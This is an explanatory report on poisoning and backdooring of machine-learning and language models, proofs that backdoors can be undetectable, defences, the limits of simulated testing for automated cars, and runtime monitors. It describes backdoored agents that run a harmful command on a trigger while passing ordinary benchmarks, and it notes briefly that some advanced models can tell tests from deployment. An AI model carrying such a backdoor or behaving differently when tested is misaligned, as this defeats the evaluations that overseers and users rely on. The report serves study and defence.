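Altering a road sign exploits a weakness the model already has, whereas poisoning the training data changes the model itself. Poisoning can work without a trigger. For example, false medical claims in the training data can mislead anyone who asks the model about that topic. Someone who trains the model or handles the finished file can also plant a backdoor directly, without poisoning the data. Either kind of tampering can happen long before the model is first used in a hospital or vehicle.

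### Where outsiders can tamper

Developers of language models collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a large collection of web images would cost about $60.

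Many developers also start from pretrained weights, the parameters of a model someone else has trained and shared. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes a demonstration called PoisonGPT, in which researchers altered an open language model to spread misinformation on chosen subjects and posted it on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Anyone who adapted it for a clinic would have started from a tampered model.

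A company hired to train a model can also plant a backdoor in it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for loan decisions. The company could plant a backdoor, then charge applicants to find out which small details to change in their applications so that the model approves them.

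### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

Suppose a model gets 200 of 10,000 held-out images wrong. A backdoored version could get the same 200 wrong, because none of the images contains the trigger. The measured error rate of 2% would be correct for ordinary images, but the buyer would learn nothing about how the model handles images with the trigger.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) define a backdoor in terms that recall D'Amour's underspecification. Many possible models have a low average error, and an attacker picks one that also misbehaves on inputs the attacker has chosen, rather than leaving the choice of model to chance. A larger test set measures the average error more precisely but does little to narrow the attacker's choice of model.

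### The 2022 proofs

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in a 2022 paper that in some cases no practical test can expose a backdoor in a model. Anyone who holds the backdoor's secret key can change an input slightly to get the answer they want, while the model looks normal to everyone else.

One proof shows that an attacker can plant hidden behaviour in any classifier without being detected by a tester who can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Even with the original model for comparison, the tester could not, in any realistic amount of time, find a single input on which the two models differ. Seeing some of the attacker's altered inputs would not help the tester make new ones. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, the codes that computers use to check where a message or file came from.

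Another proof covers a tester who can read every weight and all the training data. It applies only to two simple types of network, each with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. The tester could distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one only by solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no computer can solve quickly.

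This also limits what anyone can certify about robustness. If a training method allows such a backdoor, two of its models can be impossible to tell apart with any practical test, even though one resists adversarial examples and the other can be fooled on every input. The solvers that checked the ACAS Xu networks do not contradict this, because they are not guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time on other networks.

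### The 2026 theorem

In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to some networks with many layers. They also proved a stronger kind of undetectability, which holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses n inputs into m numbers, then

total variation distance between honest and tampered models ≤ about √(m/n)

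up to logarithmic factors. Total variation distance is the biggest difference that any test can show between two sources of models. Suppose n is 1,000,000 and m is 100, so that √(m/n) is 0.01. Ignoring the logarithmic factors, a test that raises an alarm for 5% of honest models can raise one for at most 6% of tampered models. A tester who gets an honest or a tampered model at the toss of a coin, and has to say which it is, will be right at most 50.5% of the time.

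Unlike the backdoor in the 2022 paper, this one lets the trainer take any input and produce a different one that gets almost the same output. In a system that recognises things by comparing outputs, such a pair might cause a false match. Bogdanov's team proved that nobody without the backdoor can, in a practical amount of time, find pairs whose outputs are nearly as close, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. If that assumption is false, others might be able to find such pairs too, but the tampering would be just as hard to detect.

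The theorem covers only networks that meet three conditions.

1. The first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and it has fewer outputs than inputs.
2. In the later layers, a small change going in cannot cause a very large change coming out, and a large change cannot shrink to almost nothing.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

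Digital images already meet the third condition. The others exclude many networks, since developers usually train the first layer along with the rest. The second condition also rules out networks whose later layers compress their inputs, as an ordinary image classifier's do when they reduce an image to one of ten labels.

The researchers tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their network turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier that used those numbers was about 89% accurate. They used the backdoor to change a picture of an ankle boot, and the changed picture's numbers were much closer to the original's than another boot's were. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept. It also provides little evidence of undetectability, because the network's first layer compressed 784 inputs to 256, and √(256/784) is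 0.57, which is far too large to guarantee that a tester would do little better than guessing.

In a separate experiment on single layers, the planted solution was roughly a billion times better than anything three standard search methods found. A common statistical test did not detect the tampering. But Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee no longer holds for backdoors this strong, and they leave open whether a practical test could find them.

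The theorem is therefore not evidence that a particular hospital or vehicle model has a backdoor. It does not cover typical networks with a trained first layer, and it requires a dishonest trainer, so it does not apply to outsiders who can only publish text on the web. Honest developers could use the same method to prove they trained a model, by revealing a secret pair that nobody else could have found.

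### Poisoned language models

The evidence on outsiders planting hidden behaviour comes from experiments. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

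The result suggests that larger models are easier to poison, because a larger collection of web text gives an attacker more places to put the same 250 documents. Developers had often assumed that larger models would be harder to poison, because an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data. The backdoor only produced gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and the team did not test whether it would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable product.

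In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of model as agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text to plant a backdoor meant to make the agent run a harmful command, then put each model through three further stages of training on clean data. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted the backdoor as successful if at least one attempt contained the command.

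| Parameters | Success when the trigger was part of an ordinary request | Success when the trigger was a rare string in other text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting a request as a success if any of 32 attempts works makes the attack look more reliable than it would be on a single try. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, about 93% of requests would count as successes. The researchers use this measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

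Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. They never produced the harmful command on a standard set of ordinary requests, and did so in at most 0.06% of attempts when the researchers removed the trigger from the test requests. The backdoor had little effect right after pretraining and appeared only once the models had learned to act as agents. A developer who tested only the pretrained weights could have missed it even with the right trigger.

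The amount of poison still mattered. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the training text, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for only 1.4% of requests. Souly's team needed 250 documents to produce gibberish, so that number is not enough for every attack. The 1.4% comes from a single training run with the rare trigger, which was the less effective kind.

### Medical misinformation

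Alber, Yang and colleagues studied poisoning without a trigger in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, which AHRQ, the US patient-safety agency, summarises in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They inserted AI-generated medical misinformation into a copy of the Pile, a popular collection of training text, and tested models trained on it. NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of the researchers work, reports that one of the false claims was that surgeons could safely open a patient's skull without anaesthetic.

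*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them increased by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, and common medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoned models either. The effect is much weaker than that of the backdoor in Hu's largest model, but it could reach patients and doctors who never use a trigger.

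The researchers proposed checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of harmful passages and had an F1 score of 85.7%, which together imply that about 80% of the passages it flagged were harmful. A larger share of its flags would be false alarms in a hospital, where harmful passages should be much rarer than in a test of poisoned models. The check needs no access to the model's weights and works the same way whether an error came from poisoning or arose by accident. But it depends on the database being correct and up to date.

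Some language models used in hospitals look up documents while in use. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or clinical note that the model retrieves, without any access to its training. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a paper on how health systems should manage these tools, considers this risk often more pressing than poisoned training data for models that retrieve documents.

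### Records, signatures and verified training

A provenance record lists where a model's data and weights came from. Developers can use it to favour trusted sources and, if a source later turns out to be poisoned, to find the models that used it. It does not show whether a document from a listed source is harmful, so developers also filter their data. Filtering has to be almost perfect. If an attacker gets 2,500 poisoned documents into a collection and a filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain, as many as Souly's team needed. Hu and colleagues say their most effective poisoned documents read like ordinary text, which leaves a filter little to detect.

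A developer can also digitally sign a file of weights. The signature shows who released the file and that nobody has changed it since. Checking for the original developer's signature would have exposed the altered model in the PoisonGPT demonstration. But a developer can still sign a model that they unknowingly trained on poisoned data or deliberately backdoored.

When a buyer hires a company to train a model, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest requiring the company to prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training method on the agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those alone was enough to plant a backdoor. The buyer could supply these numbers, or several organisations could generate them together. This should also block the backdoor in the 2026 theorem, which depends on the trainer choosing the random first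 layer. However, such proofs take considerably more computing than the training itself, and they do not help a buyer who is paying for the company's expertise in choosing a method, because there is then no agreed method to check.

### Scanning and retraining

Backdoor scanners look for unusual patterns in a model's weights or in how it responds to its training examples. They can catch some real backdoors, and the 2022 paper suggests that backdoors made by poisoning data probably leave traces that existing methods can detect. But attackers adapt to each new scanner, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe the contest as an unresolved game of cat and mouse. A clean scan would be almost no evidence that a model is free of the backdoors in the 2022 and 2026 proofs.

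A defender could instead wait until the model is in use and check each input for a trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this approach, assuming that the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger and that the model otherwise behaves normally on almost all inputs. The defender can then detect the trigger efficiently if the model belongs to a class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. For decision trees of moderate size, detecting the trigger is easier than learning the tree. But the paper proves that no efficient defence exists for the broader class of all moderately sized logic circuits, under a cryptographic assumption about how well programs can be scrambled. Large neural networks can do very complicated calculations, so the result for decision trees may not carry over to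 them.

Retraining on clean data has had mixed results. Souly's team found that it slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. In Hu's largest model, the more effective trigger worked 92.0% of the time after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. The 2022 paper also includes a proof that some backdoors can survive the usual training updates. The buyer does not know the trigger, so they cannot check whether retraining has worked.

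Adding random noise to inputs, as in randomised smoothing, can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how much the attacker has to change an input. An attacker who knows about the noise can design the backdoor to withstand it, for example by making the model give the wrong answer for every input close to a chosen one. The model would then give the same wrong answer for all the noisy copies of that input.

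### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

Suppose the correct output rises in a straight line with the input and is 50 for an input of 10, but an attacker has made the model output 5 instead. The defender runs the model on two other inputs chosen at random, say 4 and 6, rather than on 10. If the outputs are 20 and 30, the straight line through those points reaches 50 at an input of 10. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, so results of 50, 49, 17, 51 and 50 give a final answer of 50.

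The method works because the attacker can corrupt only a small share of inputs without spoiling the model's accuracy, so the backdoor usually won't affect the answers to randomly chosen inputs. The ordinary accuracy test cannot find the backdoor, but it is still useful because it limits how many inputs the attacker can have corrupted.

The impossibility results do not rule out this repair because they concern telling a tampered model from an honest one, which the defender does not need to do. The defender treats both in the same way and ends up with nearly the same answers. The proofs also do not guarantee that a backdoor will still work when the defender never gives the model the attacker's input. The repair depends on a property of the correct answers, in this case that they lie close to a straight line, which the attacker cannot change by tampering with the model.

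The same requirement makes the method hard to use in critical systems. The researchers have versions for correct answers that nearly follow a straight line or a polynomial, and for some simple yes-or-no rules, such as short decision trees. These versions also require inputs that are spread evenly over a known range. The researchers showed that no such method can work for every sort of data. Nobody has a formula of this kind for recognising pedestrians in camera images or tumours in scans.

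Small errors can also grow. If the model had answered 31 instead of 30 at an input of 6, the line would have reached 53 at an input of 10. In the basic version for straight-line relationships, the possible error grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so a model with hundreds of inputs would need to be very precise. Where the correct answers follow such a simple pattern, a hospital might do better to train one of the interpretable models that Rudin recommends than to rely on an outsider's model.

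## Why simulated testing can miss these failures

A buyer who cannot find a model's faults by inspecting its parameters has to test it. Developers of automated cars do much of their testing in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody and many trips can run at once. Simulated tests can still miss a failure if there are too few of them, if they leave out the situation that causes the failure, if the simulator imitates sensors or people badly, or if the failure depends on a rare condition, which an attacker may have chosen.

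### Too few trials

Suppose a car fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

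p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of 1,000-trial tests would produce no failures.

Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, to ask how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they match human drivers. The table applies the rule to the US rates they give for human drivers. The last column uses their imaginary fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

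| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 9 weeks |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 4 weeks |

These distances are minimums, because they assume that nothing goes wrong. One death would raise the first figure to about 435 million miles. If the cars' death rate were close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, and safer cars would have to drive even farther.

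Robotaxi fleets are now much larger than 100 cars. Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week in late 2025, and at that rate 275 million miles would take about two years and eight months. But the software changes during that time. If Waymo released a new version every two months, the fleet would drive about 17 million miles on each. Driving that far without a death would show only that the death rate is below about 17 per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human rate.

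Computers can simulate 275 million miles without any car having to drive them, but simulated miles are not equivalent to road miles. The 3/n rule assumes that the trials have the same mix of situations as real driving and that each ends as it would on the road. If a simulator reproduces only one in five of the failures that would happen on the road, n simulated miles without a failure put an upper limit of 15/n on the real failure rate, instead of 3/n. If the simulator cannot reproduce a certain kind of failure, no number of simulated miles puts a limit on its rate. Repeating the same few roads doesn't help much either, because the trials are no longer independent.

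One objection to the mileage argument is that it leaves out what engineers already knew about the car before it drove. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that developers always take many precautions, so the better question is how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. For example, engineers might start out 90% sure that a car causes 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, with a 10% chance that it causes 10. After 30 million miles without a death, about a ninth of the driving that Kalra and Paddock require, they could be 99.4% sure of the lower rate.

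This works well only because the bad possibility was a death rate so high that 30 million miles would probably have exposed it. If the alternative were 2 deaths per 100 million miles, still almost twice the human rate, the same driving would raise their confidence only from 90% to 94%. The initial 90% confidence also needs evidence, and in practice much of that evidence comes from simulation.

### Missing scenarios

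Suppose a developer's tests cover 99.9% of the trips a car will make, and the car handles all of those trips perfectly but fails on one in every 100 of the rest. In a million trips, 1,000 would be of a kind the developer never tested, and 10 of those would end in failure. Running a trillion more tests of the covered kind would produce no failures, so the 3/n rule would seem to limit the failure rate to 3 in a trillion, when the true rate is one in 100,000.

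Testing every combination of conditions is impossible even for simple manoeuvres. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) used 11 variables, including the number of lanes and the speed of the other vehicles, to describe a lane change on a straight highway. Trying just three values of each would take 177,147 tests. The study's detailed simulator averaged 320 seconds per test, so one computer would take about 1.8 years to run them all. These tests still wouldn't cover bends, rain, roadworks or pedestrians.

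Developers also cannot list every situation in advance. The National Academies committee calls many of the places where critical systems work "open worlds", meaning that new kinds of object, vehicle or disease will appear even within a system's operating conditions. Developers then have to collect examples of the new kind and retrain the system. Simulation can help with the retraining, but a simulator contains only what somebody has put into it or recorded.

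Tests that include a situation may also cover it poorly. Waymo knew that its cars were passing stopped school buses and updated the software to prevent this, but some cars continued to do so.

### Imperfect imitation of sensors and people

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of simulator error, false confidence and false alarms. False confidence occurs when a car passes in simulation but would fail on the road. In a false alarm, the car fails only in simulation, and engineers waste time on a fault that does not exist.

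Sorokin, Dinler and their colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both fast and detailed simulators. The fast simulators gave the driving software the exact position of every object and used a simplified model of how the car moves. With one driving system, Autoware Mini, the car failed in only one of the two simulators in 21.5% of scenarios. With the other, FrenetiX, this happened in 37.7%. In most of these scenarios, the failure appeared only in the detailed simulator.

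Even these figures overstate how well the fast simulators performed, because most of the agreement was about scenarios in which nothing went wrong. The two simulators agreed on a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. In one set of tests, in which another vehicle cut in front of the car, a search using only the fast simulator ran about 600 tests in each of six attempts and found no failure that also occurred in the detailed simulator. A search using only the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures in 320 tests. The detailed simulator may also be wrong, and the rates do not apply to ordinary driving because the researchers chose many of the scenarios for being dangerous.

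Simulators of similar quality also give different results. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which lane-keeping software would fail to keep a car in its lane. On average, only 47% of the failures they found in one simulator also occurred in two others. When they searched with two simulators at once, 70% of the failures also occurred in a third. Part of that improvement is automatic, since those failures had already occurred in two simulators. The rate also depended on the driving model being tested. With the same pair of simulators, 99% of one model's failures also occurred in the third, compared with 25% of another's.

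These experiments show how often simulators give conflicting results, but only tests on a real vehicle can show which simulator is right. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulated copy. They tested a single network that steers from camera images and a system that detects obstacles with a laser-type depth sensor and then plans a path. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives while a computer adds simulated objects to its sensor data.

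| Test | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures of the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy course, camera | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy course, depth sensor | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder course, camera | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder course, depth sensor | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, depth sensor | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

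The simulated tests wrongly predicted failure on the harder course with the camera and wrongly predicted success in two other tests. The wrong prediction of failure may have occurred because the camera network had learned from real images and the simulator's images were unfamiliar to it. The researchers think the simulator did not reproduce the change in scenery that caused the real car's errors in the unfamiliar room.

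To find the cause of the four real failures with the depth sensor, the team gave the planning software the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the fault lay in detecting the obstacles. The simulator had hidden this fault by supplying cleaner data than the real sensor did. With so few runs, a split as uneven as 0 failures in 8 against 4 in 8 would happen by chance about one time in 13, but the eight completed runs after the correction make chance a less likely explanation. It is less clear how far the results apply to full-size cars in traffic.

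A simulator can also get a vehicle's motion wrong. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), a simulated car making a fast reversing turn rotated at up to 208 degrees per second, while the real vehicle reached only 40. The researchers found the problem only when they compared the two sets of data, because neither looked wrong on its own.

Simulators can match reality closely when engineers have measured the vehicle and track in detail. *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing* (2026) reports a simulated best lap of 58.829 seconds, compared with 58.763 for the real car. But the paper cautions that a lap time is a total, so errors in different parts of the lap can cancel out. The simulated and real cars also delivered engine power differently. The close match is good evidence that the simulator can predict lap times, but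 weaker evidence that it can predict whether a car will slide on a particular bend.

People are harder to simulate than tyres because they react to what the car does. Many developers replay recordings of real traffic. Suppose the recorded car kept a steady speed, but the new software brakes. The recorded driver behind can't react and may hit the simulated car, which gives a false alarm. Developers can replace the recorded driver with a simulated one who reacts, but if simulated drivers always brake in time, the tests will miss collisions with drivers who don't.

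Industry engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour can be expensive or difficult to simulate. One added that a model can behave differently after engineers compress it to run on a vehicle's smaller computer. A simulation that uses the original model would miss that change. The National Academies committee found little in research papers, standards or engineering practice about how to evaluate learned components within a working system.

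### Rare or deliberately chosen conditions

Some failures need such a specific condition that random testing will almost never produce it. Suppose a backdoor's trigger is a grid of eight by eight squares, each either black or white. There are 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A trillion tests with random patterns would include the trigger with a probability of

10¹² / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸

or about 5 in 100 million. At a billion tests a second, a tester would need about 400 years for an even chance of finding it.

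After a trillion tests without a failure, the 3/n rule gives a maximum failure rate of 3 in a trillion. This is correct for random patterns, but the rule gives no limit on how often an attacker who knows the trigger will use it.

The calculation assumes that only one exact pattern works and that the tester knows to try grids of this size. Many real backdoors would respond to a range of similar patterns, which makes them easier to find, but a tester usually doesn't know what kind of pattern to look for. For some backdoors, researchers have proved that no practical test can find the trigger. A formal proof about every input in a range would cover any trigger in that range, but solvers can produce such proofs only for fairly small networks.

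Accidental failures can also depend on several unusual conditions occurring together. If a car fails only when low sun, a wet road and an overturned lorry coincide, and these occur independently on one trip in 100, one in 20 and one in 100,000, it will fail on one trip in 200 million. A tester who suspects the combination can simulate it in minutes. Some advanced AI models can distinguish tests from deployment, so good behaviour in a test may not continue in real use.

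### Finding failures with fewer tests

Supporters of simulation reply that developers do not have to choose tests at random. Several methods focus on dangerous situations or make better use of a few real tests, and each helps with some of the four problems.

| Method | Too few trials | Missing scenarios | Imperfect imitation | Rare or chosen conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Yes | No | No | If engineers already know the condition |
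| Adaptive stress testing | Finds failures, but not how often they happen | Only within the range it searches | No | If near misses lead towards it |
| Learned world models | Not by themselves | Partly | Partly | No |
| Pairing simulated and real tests | Yes | No | Corrects averages | No |

In importance sampling, engineers make dangerous situations more common in the tests than on the road, then give each result less weight to compensate. If P(x) is the probability of situation x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the tests, then

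estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if test i ends in failure and 0 if it does not. Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the automated car crashes in 1% of those cases and in no others. The crash rate is one in a million trips. Engineers who put a sharp cut-in in half of 10,000 tests would expect 5,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, which is again one in a million. Random tests would need 50 million trips to produce 50 crashes, so in this example the method is 5,000 times as fast.

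*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) applies this method by changing how one nearby vehicle drives while the others behave as they would in normal traffic. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) suggests similar weights might also let developers do more of their road testing on difficult routes.

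The estimate is accurate only if the assumed frequency of each situation is accurate. If sharp cut-ins really happen on one trip in 1,000, the true crash rate in the example is ten times the estimate. A situation that never appears in the tests adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is.

Subset simulation, a related method, breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Suppose one trip in ten involves another car within 20 metres, one in ten of those brings it within 10 metres, and four more one-in-ten steps lead to a crash. The crash rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, but engineers can estimate the probability of each step from about a thousand simulated trips. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), some companies already use similar techniques but find them hard to apply when a scenario has many variables.

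Adaptive stress testing uses a second learned program to search for failures. The program adds small errors to what the car perceives and gets a higher score when they bring the car closer to a crash, especially if the errors are likely. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried this method on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the program altered the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The researchers also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a model to generate error patterns, keeps the most dangerous 30% and trains the model again on those.

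| Method | Tests | Tests ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 tests, but by the 3/n rule this shows only that they cause collisions in fewer than about 0.15% of tests. The diffusion method's collision rate was therefore at least 20 times as high, not counting the 1,000 tests in its main training run.

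The 94.6% is not an estimate of how often the truck would crash. Adaptive stress testing had learned to produce errors that were much less likely than those from the diffusion method, and it tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. In four of the diffusion method's nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. The other five resulted from faults in the planning software, which engineers can fix. Both methods changed only the perceived position of one vehicle, so neither could have revealed that the truck misreads a police officer's signals.

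These searches work because the program can use a near miss to get closer to a failure. A backdoor may not produce near misses. If 63 of the 64 squares in the grid match the trigger, the model may behave exactly as it does when none match, in which case the search is no better than guessing.

Running easy tests in a fast simulator saves time too. In the *SimFusion* experiments, a small learned model predicted when the fast and detailed simulators would agree, and the system used the detailed one only when they might disagree. In the same time, it found on average 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone. But when the researchers used the detailed simulator to rerun a sample of tests that had passed in the fast one, 16% failed for FrenetiX and 20% failed in Autoware Mini's emergency-braking scenario.

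### Learned world models

A learned world model is trained on recordings to predict what a car's sensors will record next, given what the car does. Developers can use it to change the weather in a recorded drive, for example, or add a vehicle that was not there. This can fill some gaps in scenario coverage and make simulated images more realistic.

A world model is learned from recordings, so it can be wrong about situations that are rare in them, which are often the ones developers most want to test. A realistic image is weak evidence that the test will give the right result. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found that only 61 reported more than one type of measurement, such as both how closely the sensor data matched and how the car behaved. They stress that even multiple types of measurement do not show which differences change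 a test's result.

*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey of test-generation methods, found that relatively few studies used a driving simulator in their evaluations and concluded that a simulator is not essential for judging a generated scenario. That may be true for judging whether a scenario looks plausible, but finding out whether it exposes a failure requires running a driving system through it.

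### Pairing simulated and real tests

Developers can use a simulator without assuming it is accurate. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the same situations in simulation and in reality, measures how closely the results agree, and uses many extra simulated tests to improve the estimate of the real-world average. If the simulator is consistently too optimistic, the paired tests reveal the difference and the calculation corrects for it.

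With plenty of simulated tests, the number of real tests needed for the same precision falls to a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results.

| Correlation | Real tests needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 190 |
| 0.7 | 510 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.3 | 910 |

The method is best suited to averages, such as how closely a car usually follows its planned path. Luo's team says developers must test separately for rare extremes and known types of failure. Suppose again that a simulator reproduces one in five real failures, this time with no false alarms. The correlation between simulated and real results is then about 0.45, which reduces the number of real tests needed by only a fifth. Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles would become about 7 billion.

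## Monitors and backup systems that act during operation

Testing cannot find every failure before a model goes into use, so engineers add components that look for errors while the system is running.

| Safeguard | What it observes | When it intervenes | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar-input detector | How far an input is from the training data | The distance passes a limit | The system discards the answer or refers the case to a person |
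| Abstention | The model's confidence score | The score falls below a limit | The system withholds the answer |
| Conformal prediction | The probability of each possible answer | Several answers remain plausible, or none | A person reviews the case |
| Consistency check | Answers to slightly altered copies of the input | The answers differ | The system withholds the answer |
| Rule monitor | The model's outputs over time | The outputs break a written safety rule | The vehicle slows, stops or uses a backup |
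| Simplex design | Position, speed and other physical measurements | The backup would soon be unable to recover | A simple controller takes over |

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

As a model processes an image, it calculates internal values called features. One kind of detector measures how far a new image's features are from those of the training images. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, scales differences relative to how much the features normally vary. For example, if two features both average 10, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 5, a value of 15 is five standard deviations from the average for the first and one for the second.

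*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 medical data sets. When images resembled the training data but differed in content, such as by showing another type of cancer, ordinary softmax confidence distinguished them from familiar images with an average AUROC of 0.53. The best detector, which combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, scored 0.96, and the next best scored 0.81. The researchers caution that the best score depends heavily on differences in equipment. The same detector did much worse on a different cell type from the same scanner and institution.

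Confidence could even be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. One model that identified instruments in gallbladder operations had an average confidence of 79% when it labelled familiar images "grasper", but 94% when it gave that label to images of unfamiliar robotic instruments.

How familiar an image is to a model does not determine whether the model's answer is right. For example, light smoke in the corner of a surgical image may not affect how a model identifies the instrument, in which case rejecting the image would discard a correct answer.

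Pooling data from different hospitals can make a failure detector look better than it is, as it did with Zech's pneumonia model. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) found this in tests of methods for detecting badly outlined organs in scans.

### Withholding uncertain answers

In a 2023 benchmark, Bungert and colleagues tested nine confidence measures on chest X-rays, skin lesions, lung nodules and microscope images of cells. They removed the least confident answers one at a time and averaged the error rate over all steps. Suppose one of four answers is wrong. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the error rates are 25%, 0%, 0% and 0%, an average of 6%. If it has the highest, they are 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%, an average of 52%.

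The averages ranged from 0.5% to 0.8% for skin lesions like those in the training data, and from 45.5% to 51.1% for lesion types missing from that data. No measure reliably prevented silent failures, and none of the more elaborate measures consistently beat softmax confidence. Some did well on images from one clinic and badly on those from another.

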